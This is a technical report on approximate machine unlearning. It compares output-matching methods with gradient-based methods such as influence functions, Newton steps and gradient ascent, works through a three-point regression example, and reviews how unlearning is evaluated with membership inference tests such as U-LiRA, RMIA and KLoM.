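# Approximate machine unlearning: matching a reference output distribution versus reconstructing the gradients of removed data

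## What approximate unlearning tries to reproduce

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine learning model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been used. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Deleting a person's record from a database does not change the models already trained on it. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, so researchers could no longer use their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

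The *forget set* is the group of training examples whose influence must be removed, and the *retain set* is all the rest. Training on both together produced the *original model*. Training from scratch on the retain set alone, with the same procedure, would produce the *retrained model*, which some papers call the oracle. The retrained model is the standard of comparison because the forget set had no influence on it. Unlearning has to remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set, so the model should often still get removed examples right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes from which two circles and a star are removed. The retrained model still recognises the circles, because plenty of other circles remain, but it fails on the star, because the dataset had few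 others like it.

Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set holds only samples. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction but argue that "unlearning" should mean only matching a retrained model for a precisely specified forget set. This report follows their usage, which is older.

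Retraining a model for each deletion request can be impractical. Ginart and colleagues point out that large models can take weeks to train and consume a great deal of electricity, and deletion requests arrive one at a time. SISA reduces the work by splitting the data into shards and training one model on each, so that a request affects only one of them, though Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, warn that this may still be too demanding for some. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) notes that SISA saves nothing if the forget set is spread over every shard. Retraining also requires keeping the full dataset, which *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) lists as its main drawback. In federated learning, where the data stay on users' devices, the operator may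 never have had the dataset. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, suggests that companies that already retrain their models regularly could collect requests and honour them all at the next run, though this helps only if the law allows the delay.

### A model with one weight

The smallest useful example has three data points, written as (input, target): A is (1, 1), B is (2, 2) and C is (1, 4). The model predicts y as w times x, so it has a single weight, w. Each point contributes half its squared error to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and a penalty of ½w² discourages large weights. With all three points the loss is

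L(w) = ½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 2)² + ½(w − 4)² + ½w²

Its derivative is (w − 1) + 2(2w − 2) + (w − 4) + w, which simplifies to 7w − 9. Setting that to zero gives the original model, w = 9/7, or about 1.286. Let C be the forget set. Without C, the derivative is 6w − 5, so the retrained model has w = 5/6, or about 0.833. Each method below starts from 9/7 and is judged by how close it comes to 5/6 after removing C.

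C is an outlier. A and B lie on the line y = x, and C pulls the weight well above what they support. Removing A instead of C would move the weight only from 1.286 to 1.333. The model retrained without C predicts 0.833 where C's target is 4, so its loss on C is 5.01, compared with 3.68 for the original model. A cruder method might set w to 0, which raises the loss on C to 8. Although this higher loss could be mistaken for more thorough forgetting, the weight is then 0.833 away from the retrained weight, farther than the original weight, which is 0.452 away.

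### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training a neural network involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The definitions therefore compare distributions over models. Write D for the full training data, F for the forget set and D∖F for the retain set. Ginart and colleagues define exact deletion, for a single removed point, as equality in distribution. For a whole forget set the condition becomes

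Unlearn(Train(D), F, D) =ᵈ Train(D∖F)

where =ᵈ means that both sides produce every possible model with the same probability. The condition has to hold for every dataset and every forget set. Retraining satisfies it trivially. For large neural networks almost nothing else does.

Approximate unlearning loosens the equality. The usual form borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result, and later papers generally credit it to Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

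Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F, D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[Train(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Unlearn(Train(D), F, D) ∈ T] + δ

Under this definition, unlearning and retraining produce a model with any given property about equally often. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. For example, if δ is zero, ε is 0.1, and retraining yields a model with some property in 10% of runs, unlearning must yield one in roughly 9% to 11% of runs. δ is a small allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds that limit. When both are zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning. When both are small, membership inference (guessing from a model whether an example was in its training data) works hardly better on the removed examples than it would after retraining.

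This is stricter than requiring weights close to the retrained ones. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a linear model in which each training point controls its own weight. That weight is non-zero if the point was present and exactly zero if it was absent, so a removal method that only shrinks it to nearly zero still reveals that the point was in the training data. The same problem arises in the three-point example. Training there is deterministic, so retraining always gives exactly 5/6, and a method that always returns 0.834 fails the definition for any δ below 1. The usual remedy is to add enough noise to hide the leftover error. Guo and colleagues add a random term to the training loss, and Neel and colleagues add random noise to the updated weights.

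Thudi and colleagues object more fundamentally that different datasets can produce the same model. Training on A, B and the point (2, 55/14) gives a weight of exactly 9/7, even though C is not in the data. They call it forging to construct such a substitute deliberately, and conclude that closeness in weights cannot define unlearning, since an operator could leave the model untouched and present a dataset that would have produced it. This defeats any claim that a finished set of weights proves removal. It is a weaker objection to the (ε, δ) definition, which constrains a procedure and compares it with retraining on one particular retain set. But an outsider who receives a single model cannot check whether that definition is met, so in practice the proof has to come from auditing the procedure.

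### Closeness in weights and closeness in outputs

Both definitions above concern weights, but much of the literature requires only that outputs be close. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, call unlearning strong when the two distributions over weights are close, and weak when only the models' final outputs are. (Neel and colleagues use the same two adjectives to describe the running time of successive deletions instead.) Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use an output-based definition called "Retrain Equivalence", which requires the average squared distance between the unlearned and the retrained model's predictions on a set of test inputs to stay below a chosen tolerance.

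Closeness in weights implies closeness in outputs, because a model computes its outputs from its weights. A statement about outputs, such as "the predicted probability on this image exceeds 0.9", is true for some set of weight settings. The (ε, δ) inequalities already cover every such set, so the guarantee applies to outputs with the same ε and δ. With plain distance, if moving the weights by one unit can change an output by at most L, then weights a distance r apart give outputs at most L times r apart. In the three-point example, L is the size of the input, so the gap of 0.452 between the original and retrained weights becomes a gap of 0.452 in the prediction at x = 1 and of 0.905 at x = 2. In a deep network L can be very large, so the weights must be very close to guarantee similar outputs.

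Matching predictions do not imply matching weights. The one-weight model can't show this, because a single prediction at any non-zero input determines w. But suppose the model has two weights, u and v, and predicts (u + v) times x. The settings u = 5/6, v = 0 and u = 100, v = −99.17 then give practically the same prediction at every input, although the weights are far apart. When a model has more weights than the data can determine, there are many directions in which its weights can change a lot while its predictions barely change.

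*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tested image classifiers after removing one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, in one case by fine-tuning the model on random labels for that class. Accuracy on the removed class fell to 0%, the same as for a model retrained without it. But a simple linear classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer recovered the class with 92.5% accuracy, close to the 94.0% it reached on the original model. The fair comparison is with the retrained model, where the same probe reached 77.4%, because features learned from other classes also help to separate the missing one. When one of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100 was removed, the probe was more accurate on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the model fine-tuned on random labels (79.0%). Models with equal accuracy on a removed class can therefore differ internally, but information about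 that class inside a network is not by itself evidence that unlearning failed.

There are still practical reasons to compare outputs instead of weights. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) observe in *Attribute-to-Delete* that checking the weight-based definition would mean comparing distributions in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. The retrained weights are also not always a definite target. They are unique when the loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, as in the three-point example, but in a deep network the loss and the data do not fully determine them. However, matching outputs does not show whether the weights are safe to share. Matching predictions may be enough for an operator who only answers queries, but one who shares the model for others to fine-tune has to consider what the weights contain.

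### Gradient, Hessian, KL divergence and distillation

The *gradient* of a loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Each example contributes its own part of the gradient. At the original weight of 9/7, C contributes −19/7, while A, B and the penalty together contribute +19/7. Training is finished at this weight because the contributions sum to zero. Removing C leaves a gradient of +19/7, so further training would lower the weight.

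The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives. It describes curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, and therefore how far they must move before the gradient reaches zero. In the example it is a single number, 7 with all three points and 6 without C. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion times a billion entries, far too many to compute or store in full.

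The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over a set of outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log(P(k)/Q(k))

where the sum runs over the outcomes k. It is zero only when the two are equal, and the order matters. With P giving two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and Q giving each 0.5, KL(P‖Q) is 0.37 while KL(Q‖P) is 0.51. For a model that predicts a number, one can read the prediction as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, and the divergence between two predictions is then half their squared difference. At C's input, the original and retrained models are 0.10 apart on this scale.

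*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher, usually by minimising the KL divergence between their output distributions. The teacher's probabilities for all possible answers can carry more information than a single correct label.

### Two families of methods

One family of methods works through gradients. The gradient of the loss on the retained data is zero at the retrained model, so a method that could supply this gradient at any setting of the weights could find that model by ordinary training. Computing the gradient directly requires going through all the retained data again, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. These methods instead estimate or reconstruct it, or subtract the forget set's contribution. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients and curvature to estimate how the weights would shift if an example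 were removed. Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, state the principle most explicitly. They combine a penalty for moving away from the old weights with a penalty for changing the old predictions, so that the two together reconstruct the gradient of the past training loss. The calculation determines how the model should treat the removed data, so nobody has to decide this in advance. The reconstruction is the weak point because it generally relies on the original model having reached a minimum, and often on the curvature staying much the same between the old weights and the new.

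The other family of methods works from outputs. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) defines the ideal objective as minimising the average KL divergence, over the forget set, between the retrained model's output distribution and that of the model under repair. Because the retrained model does not exist, these methods substitute a reference distribution and distil toward it, usually while also training on some retained data to preserve performance on it. The reference may be uniform over all classes, an average of the model's outputs on examples it never trained on, or a prediction of what the retrained model would output. These methods need no Hessian and do not require the original model to be at a minimum, but their results depend on the choice of reference. In the three-point example, training only on C's input toward a reference of 5/6 gives exactly the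 right weight. A reference of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5, which overshoots the right weight and ends 0.333 below it, whereas the original weight was 0.452 above it.

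## How closeness to a retrained model is measured

Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, but researchers who test a method usually retrain anyway, on models small enough to make this practical, so that they can compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. They check how accurate both models are on the retain set, the forget set and a test set that neither has seen. They also check how easily an attacker could tell that the unlearned model was once trained on the forget set. Some also measure the distance between the two models' weights. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 methods using 11 measures and concluded that no single measure is enough.

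### Membership inference

A model tends to be more confident on examples it trained on than on similar ones it didn't train on. Membership inference attacks exploit this difference. The simplest attacks apply one rule to every example, such as "if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.95, it trained on the example".

In an ordinary membership inference attack, the attacker tries to distinguish training examples from ones the model never saw. When the attack is used to test unlearning, the attacker instead tries to distinguish examples that were trained on and then removed from ones the model never saw. If unlearning reproduced retraining exactly, no attacker could do this better than by guessing.

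Most attacks give each example a score and count scores above a chosen threshold as membership. A lower threshold catches more of the removed examples (the true positive rate) but also wrongly flags more of the unseen ones (the false positive rate). Plotting the first rate against the second for every threshold gives a curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen removed example scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Suppose two removed examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unseen ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The removed example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. An AUC well below 50% is also a problem, because the attacker can treat low scores as membership instead, which turns 40% into 60%.

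The 50% target assumes that the removed examples resemble the unseen examples they are compared with. If the forget set consists of unusually hard images, even a retrained model will be less confident on them than on ordinary unseen images, so its AUC will be below 50%. Comparing a method's AUC with the retrained model's is therefore safer.

The AUC can also look acceptable when the attacker identifies a few examples with near certainty. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1% of the removed examples. They tested a method that raises the loss on the forget set, and their attack found at least 20% of the removed images on two standard datasets. On text, it found up to 54% of the removed sequences. They chose examples that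 were vulnerable to attack, and argue that the usual practice of removing random examples underestimates how much a model leaks.

### Testing each example separately: U-LiRA and RMIA

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) introduces U-LiRA, which adapts an earlier likelihood-ratio attack called LiRA and builds a separate test for each example. Separate tests are needed because some examples are easier to classify than others. A model may give the right label a probability of 0.99 for a clear photograph of a horse that it did not train on, but only 0.6 for a blurry one that it did. A single threshold between those values would misjudge whether each photograph was in the training data.

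The tester first trains many "shadow" models on data that include the example and runs the unlearning algorithm on each to remove it. The tester then trains many more without the example. Each model gives the example's correct label some probability p, which the tester converts to log(p/(1 − p)) to spread out values near 0 and 1. The tester fits one bell curve to the results from the unlearned models, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another to the results from the models that never saw the example, with μ₀ and σ₀. If the model under test gives the value v, the estimated probability that it unlearned the example is

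N(v; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(v; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(v; μ₀, σ₀²)]

where N is the height of the bell curve at v. For instance, let the unlearned models average 3 and the others 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 3 then gives a probability of 0.88, and a value of 2, halfway between, gives 0.5. If the two curves coincide, the answer is 0.5 for every value and the attack is reduced to guessing.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each algorithm, half used as shadow models and half as targets. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler attack that applies one rule to all images were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest unlearning algorithms, the simpler attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete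 forgetting, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the simpler attack. The two attacks ranked the algorithms in a similar order, so the simpler one may be good enough for choosing between methods even though it understates the leakage.

U-LiRA also detects when a method suppresses the removed data too strongly. When the same researchers removed random strings from Google's PaLM 2 language model, U-LiRA had difficulty detecting the strings after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, it was as accurate as it had been before unlearning, because the model now assigned these strings abnormally low probabilities.

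The attack assumes a tester who knows the training procedure and can train hundreds of models on similar data. Few real attackers could do this. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes tests meant for evaluation from attacks under realistic limits, such as seeing only the model's outputs. The tester's extra knowledge and resources are useful for evaluation because the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of how well an unlearning method works.

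RMIA, short for robust membership inference attack, needs far fewer models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed it for ordinary membership inference, and unlearning researchers later adopted it. For an example x, the attack divides the probability that the tested model gives the correct label by the average probability from a few reference models:

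r(x) = p_tested(x) / p_reference(x)

RMIA calculates a ratio r(x), which is the probability the tested model gives an example x divided by the average probability the reference models give it. It then calculates the same ratio for many other examples z drawn at random from the same population. The score of x is the share of these for which r(x)/r(z) is at least γ, a constant of 1 or more. Suppose the tested model gives x a probability of 0.9 and the reference models average 0.6, so r(x) is 1.5. If 930 of 1,000 random examples have a ratio of 1.5 or less, the score with γ = 1 is 0.93. Dividing by the reference models' average corrects for how easy x is, and comparing x with random examples corrects for how confident the tested model is in general. With a single reference model, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's on models trained on CIFAR-100.

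Mirlach and colleagues use a simpler version that takes the logarithm of r(x) as the score, with four reference models trained only on the retain set. Their retrained models had AUCs of 49.98% after removing 1% of CIFAR-10 and 50.19% after removing 10%, as expected since the removed images were chosen at random.

### KLoM and the model that guesses at random

An unlearning algorithm can pass U-LiRA by ruining the model. If it returns a model that gives the same output for every image, the attack can't distinguish removed images from unseen ones, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Georgiev and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem. When they raised the loss on the forget set too aggressively, U-LiRA's accuracy came close to 50%, but the model's accuracy on new images dropped by 20%. A U-LiRA result therefore needs to be reported with the model's accuracy.

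Their alternative, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), compares the unlearned models with retrained ones directly. The margin is a measure of how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. For each example x,

KLoM(x) = KL(margins of retrained models at x ‖ margins of unlearned models at x)

The test compares 100 models retrained without the forget set with 100 models trained on all the data and then put through the unlearning algorithm. For each example, it sorts each group's margins into 20 bins and calculates the divergence between the two histograms. Empty bins get a probability of 0.00001, which keeps the divergence finite and limits it to about 12. The constant-output model scores badly because all its margins are in one bin, while those of the retrained models are mostly in others.

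KLoM does not assume normal distributions, and it works on removed, retained and new examples. It needs around 100 runs of the unlearning algorithm, while U-LiRA generally needs about 2,000. But KLoM's results depend on the choice of bins, and it measures an algorithm's behaviour over many runs, whereas U-LiRA evaluates each model individually. Naderloui and colleagues argue for two separate tests, one for whether the model unlearned an example or never saw it, and one for whether an output came from an unlearned or a retrained model. The constant-output model passes the first test but fails the second.

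### The average gap

Many papers summarize their results in one number, the average gap to retraining. This is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models, in percentage points, averaged over four metrics: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and membership-inference AUC.

| | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
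| Retrained model | 100 | 94 | 94 | 50 | 0 |
| Method 1 | 97 | 91 | 91 | 53 | 3.0 |
| Method 2 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 60 | 2.5 |

Method 2 has the smaller gap because its three perfect accuracies outweigh its AUC, the result that matters most for privacy. But it leaves the removed examples far more exposed. Its AUC of 60% is about what Mirlach and colleagues measured for an original model before any unlearning.

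Comparing unlearning methods requires looking at the separate components of the average gap, because the average alone can mislead. When Mirlach and colleagues removed 1% of CIFAR-10, the unmodified original model had an average gap of 3.88, slightly better than the 3.94 of AMUN, an established unlearning method. On a second version of the gap, which averages only test accuracy and AUC, AMUN did better, with 3.90 against the original model's 5.14. In the same experiment, another method had an almost perfect AUC of 50.5% but an average gap of 17.6, because its accuracy had collapsed.

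Even the separate accuracies can make two models look closer than they are. If both are right on 94 of 100 images, they may be wrong about different ones and disagree on as many as 12.

### Errors near the removed data

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) looked at which examples an unlearned model gets wrong. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and removed half of the couch images from the training set. Because the other half stayed, a retrained model still recognised 99.7% of the remaining couches. The results are averages over five runs.

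A method based on influence functions had the second-best average gap, 6.6 points (with a different membership test as the fourth component). Its accuracy on the whole retain set was within 0.3 points of the retrained model's, but on the remaining couches it was only 74.6%, 25 points below the retrained model. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, was 1.3 points off on the whole retain set and 33.1 points off on the couches. The remaining couches make up half a percent of the retain set, so a drop of 33 points on them lowers the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The model after gradient ascent also recognised fewer new images of couches, 31.0% compared with 49.6% for the retrained model.

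Dolgova and Stich call this localized collateral forgetting, meaning errors outside the forget set that retraining would have avoided, concentrated on the examples most similar to the removed data. They derive it for gradient ascent in linear regression. Each step on a removed example x_f moves the weights in the direction of x_f, so the prediction for a retained example x_q shifts in proportion to the dot product ⟨x_q, x_f⟩. The expected extra squared error grows with the square of that dot product, apart from a term that becomes negligible as the dataset grows. Random labels on the forget set have a similar effect. Further training on the retain set can correct the predictions for retained examples, but according to the same analysis, predictions for new examples close to the forget set may still be wrong.

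Unlearning can also weaken the privacy of the retained data. For two of the strongest methods that Hayes and colleagues tested, more than half of the retained examples became easier to identify as training data after unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues report both the mean and the 95th percentile of KLoM. The percentile helps to expose uneven errors, but it could still miss a failure confined to half a percent of the retain set, so testers have to check the examples nearest to the removed ones separately.

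### How much retrained models differ from each other

All of these measures treat retraining as a fixed standard, but retrained models also differ from each other. Yang and Yeung (2026) measured this variation in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small open language models a set of made-up facts, then repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten. In one setup for each of five model families, they ran this retraining three times and compared the retrained models' losses on each forgotten fact, using wordings that had appeared in no training data. The 90th-percentile difference was 0.93 nats in the median family and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the five.

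A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural, so a difference of 0.93 nats is a factor of about 2.5 in probability, and 2.92 nats is a factor of nearly 19. An unlearned model within 0.93 nats of one retrained model may be as close to it as a second retrained model would be. Differences between methods smaller than 0.93 nats are therefore not evidence that one of them unlearns better. This threshold is a rough estimate from only three runs per family, and it applies to small language models and invented facts, so other settings need their own estimate.

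A fixed pass mark can also be so strict that even retrained models usually fail it. Yang and Yeung first required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. The retrained model met this in only 11 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, and the original model, which had trained on those facts, met it in 4. They therefore replaced the threshold with tolerances based on the differences between retraining runs.

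Image classifiers also vary from run to run. Hayes and colleagues took one image that the U-LiRA attack could usually identify as removed (its average estimated probability was above 0.9) and tested the attack on 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training data. The attack was wrong about ten of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mirlach and colleagues, the forget accuracy of three retrained models had a standard deviation of 1.24 points when the forget set was 1% of the data. The average gaps of the two best methods differed by only 0.43 points, and three runs are weak evidence for a difference that small.

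## Estimating the effect of removed data with one gradient or Newton step

At the end of training, the gradients of the training examples cancel out. Removing an example upsets this balance, and the curvature of the loss determines how far the weights must move to restore it. In the 1970s, statisticians developed this calculation to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning, originally to trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it.

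### The influence function and the Newton step

To derive the influence function, multiply the forget set's loss by a number t, which is 1 when the examples are fully present and 0 when they are gone. Write g_F for the gradient of the forget set's loss and g_R for the gradient of everything else, including the penalty on large weights. For each t, the best weights w(t) satisfy

g_R(w(t)) + t · g_F(w(t)) = 0

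Differentiating with respect to t gives H · dw/dt + g_F = 0, where H is the Hessian of the whole loss. The influence-function estimate takes the rate of change at t = 1 and extends it in a straight line to t = 0. Starting from the original weights w*, this gives

w_influence = w* + H⁻¹ g_F(w*)

In the three-point example, w* is 9/7, H is 7 and C's gradient is −19/7, so the step gives 9/7 − 19/49 = 44/49, or about 0.898. This is 6/7 of the way from w* to the retrained weight of 5/6. The step falls short because its Hessian still includes C. The true Hessian is 6 + t, where t falls from 1 to 0 as C is removed, so the weight changes faster near the end of the removal than at the start.

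The Newton step uses the Hessian of the retained data, H_R, instead. It approximates the retained loss by a quadratic around w* and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic:

w_Newton = w* − H_R⁻¹ g_R(w*) = w* + H_R⁻¹ g_F(w*)

The two expressions are equal because g_R and g_F cancel at the original weights. With H_R = 6, the step ends at 9/7 − 19/42 = 5/6. The second expression is more useful in practice because it requires only the forget set's gradient and a Hessian that the operator can compute in advance. The quadratic in effect replaces the retained data, and Khan and Swaroop's knowledge-adaptation priors extend this idea.

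| Removed | Influence-function step | Newton step | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.898 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| A and C | 0.939 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Removing A as well more than doubles the error of the influence-function step, from 0.065 to 0.139, because its Hessian now includes two examples that should be gone. But the influence-function step takes less computation, because one inverse Hessian serves every deletion request, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each forget set (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*). Inverting the Hessian of a model with p weights takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid the inversion by solving H · v = g_F for v iteratively. Each iteration needs only a Hessian-vector product, which for a single example takes about as long as computing a gradient.

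### When one step is exact and how the error grows

A Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, because the curvature is the same everywhere. Most losses are not quadratic. In logistic regression, an example's curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If removing data makes the model less confident, the curvature rises as the parameters change, and a step based on the original curvature goes too far.

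The error also depends on how much data is removed. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) shows that the influence function's error in predicting the change in test loss is at most a constant times the square of the share of data removed. The change itself is roughly proportional to that share, so removing ten times as many examples changes the test loss about ten times as much but raises the bound on the error a hundredfold. The result holds only for small forget sets, and it assumes a unique minimum and a Hessian that is invertible and changes smoothly.

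Koh, Ang and colleagues tested larger removals in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and chose 1,700 groups from each, containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, which should make the approximation worse. The influence function ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. But it usually underestimated the size of the effect, and the Newton step was much more accurate.

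Influence functions are therefore better at finding the examples that matter than at removing their effect. Kleiman and colleagues use them to drop examples with little influence from the forget set before running another unlearning method, which cut the running time by up to about half. This risks dropping a cluster of near-duplicates that each have little influence alone but a large effect together, a possibility that Koh and colleagues raise.

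Rubinstein and Hopkins calculated how the errors scale for logistic regression on random Gaussian data. When k of n examples are removed at random and the model has d weights, the Newton step's average error is proportional to kd/n². The average gap between the Newton and influence-function estimates is proportional to √(kd) · (k + d)/n². Both results ignore logarithmic factors and assume that k and d are well below √n. When one example is removed and the model has 100 weights, the gap is about ten times the Newton step's error.

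Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* that when a model has about as many weights as training examples, one Newton step is unreliable even for removing a single example. A second step is enough if the forget set stays small, but it requires using the retained data again to compute the gradient at the new weights.

### Certified removal

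To satisfy the (ε, δ) definition, the error left by the Newton step must be small enough for noise to hide. Guo and colleagues bound this error by looking at the gradient of the retained loss after the step, which would be zero at the retrained model. If the forget set contains m of n examples, the norm of this leftover gradient is at most

4γG²m² / (λ²(n − m))

Here G is the largest gradient any single example can contribute, γ measures how quickly the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The bound assumes that no input vector is longer than 1. For least squares, γ is zero, so there is no leftover gradient to hide. The bound grows in proportion to m² when all m examples are removed at once, but only in proportion to m when they are removed one at a time with a new Hessian each time.

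This bound can be too loose to use in practice. For logistic regression, G is 1 and γ is 1/4. With a million examples and λ = 0.001, the bound for one removal is 1, which is as large as the largest gradient a single example could have contributed. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a second bound from the actual data and step. When the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the second bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the first, though still well above the true leftover gradient.

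Guo and colleagues add a term b·w to the training loss, where w is the weight vector and b is a random vector. Suppose the Newton step leaves this loss with a gradient u on the retained data. The updated weights would be the exact minimum on that data if the random vector had been b − u instead of b. An observer who does not know b cannot tell which vector was used if both are about equally likely. If the norm of u is at most β, drawing b with a probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/β) keeps the two likelihoods within a factor of e^ε of each other.

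The three-point example illustrates how much noise is needed. The influence-function step leaves a gradient of 6 · 44/49 − 5 = 0.388 on the retained data. If this were the bound β, then ε = 1 would require noise that moves the retrained weight by 0.065 on average, which equals the error the noise has to hide. With ε = 0.1, the average movement would be 0.65, more than the 0.452 that separates the original model from the retrained one.

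The bounds add up over successive removals, and the operator has to retrain once the total exceeds the amount the noise can mask. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, using a linear classifier on top of a network trained on other, public data. Allowing more than 10,000 removals before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, while training the classifier took 124 seconds. Removing unusual examples, such as oddly shaped digits, added more to the total than removing typical ones.

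The guarantee depends on strong convexity, which here comes from the penalty λ. Without a lower bound on curvature, the gradient can be small even far from the minimum. A gradient of 0.01 puts the weight 0.01 from the minimum if the curvature is 1, but 100 away if the curvature is 0.0001. Useful values of λ tend to be small, which makes bounds that divide by λ² or λ³ very loose. Rubinstein and Hopkins get tighter bounds by requiring strong convexity only near the point where the Newton step lands. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses noise shaped to match the Hessian to cover cases where the retrained model is far from the original, but its working examples are still linear models with a convex penalty.

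### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent replaces the inverse Hessian with a single number, the learning rate η:

w_new = w* + η g_F(w*)

With one weight, this is the Newton step if η is 1/6, but with many weights, no single η can be right in every direction. If the curvature of the retained loss is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the correct multipliers are 0.01 and 1.

Repeated Newton steps settle at the retrained model, where the gradient on the retained data is zero, but repeated gradient ascent steps can move past it because they ignore the retained data. In the three-point example with η = 0.1, the weight is 1.014 after one ascent step and 0.716 after two, which is already below the retrained value of 5/6. After ten steps it is −3.04. To counteract this, variants such as NegGrad+ also train on the retain set.

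Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, identify a setting in which a single ascent step does work. They study two-class models trained until the weights point in, or close to, a direction that separates the classes by a wide margin. In a linear model, these weights are a weighted sum of the training examples,

w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

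where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1) and λᵢ is its coefficient. The loss gradient on a removed example is a multiple of that example's own term, so an ascent step of the right size deletes the term exactly. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, retraining would hardly change the other coefficients, and the result points in almost the same direction as the retrained model.

The same researchers extend the proof to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but only under severe assumptions. The dot product between any two examples, each of length about 1, can be at most 0.01 divided by the product of four, the number of examples and the number of hidden units. For 1,000 examples and 100 units, that is 0.000000025, whereas random vectors with a million dimensions typically have dot products of around 0.001. The step size must also be right,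 and very large when the model fits the removed example well, because the gradient is then tiny. The theorem shows only that the new weights point in nearly the same direction as one approximate solution for the retained data, which is not an (ε, δ) guarantee. A network can have several such solutions, so Melamed and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary for successful unlearning.

### Guarantees for non-convex losses

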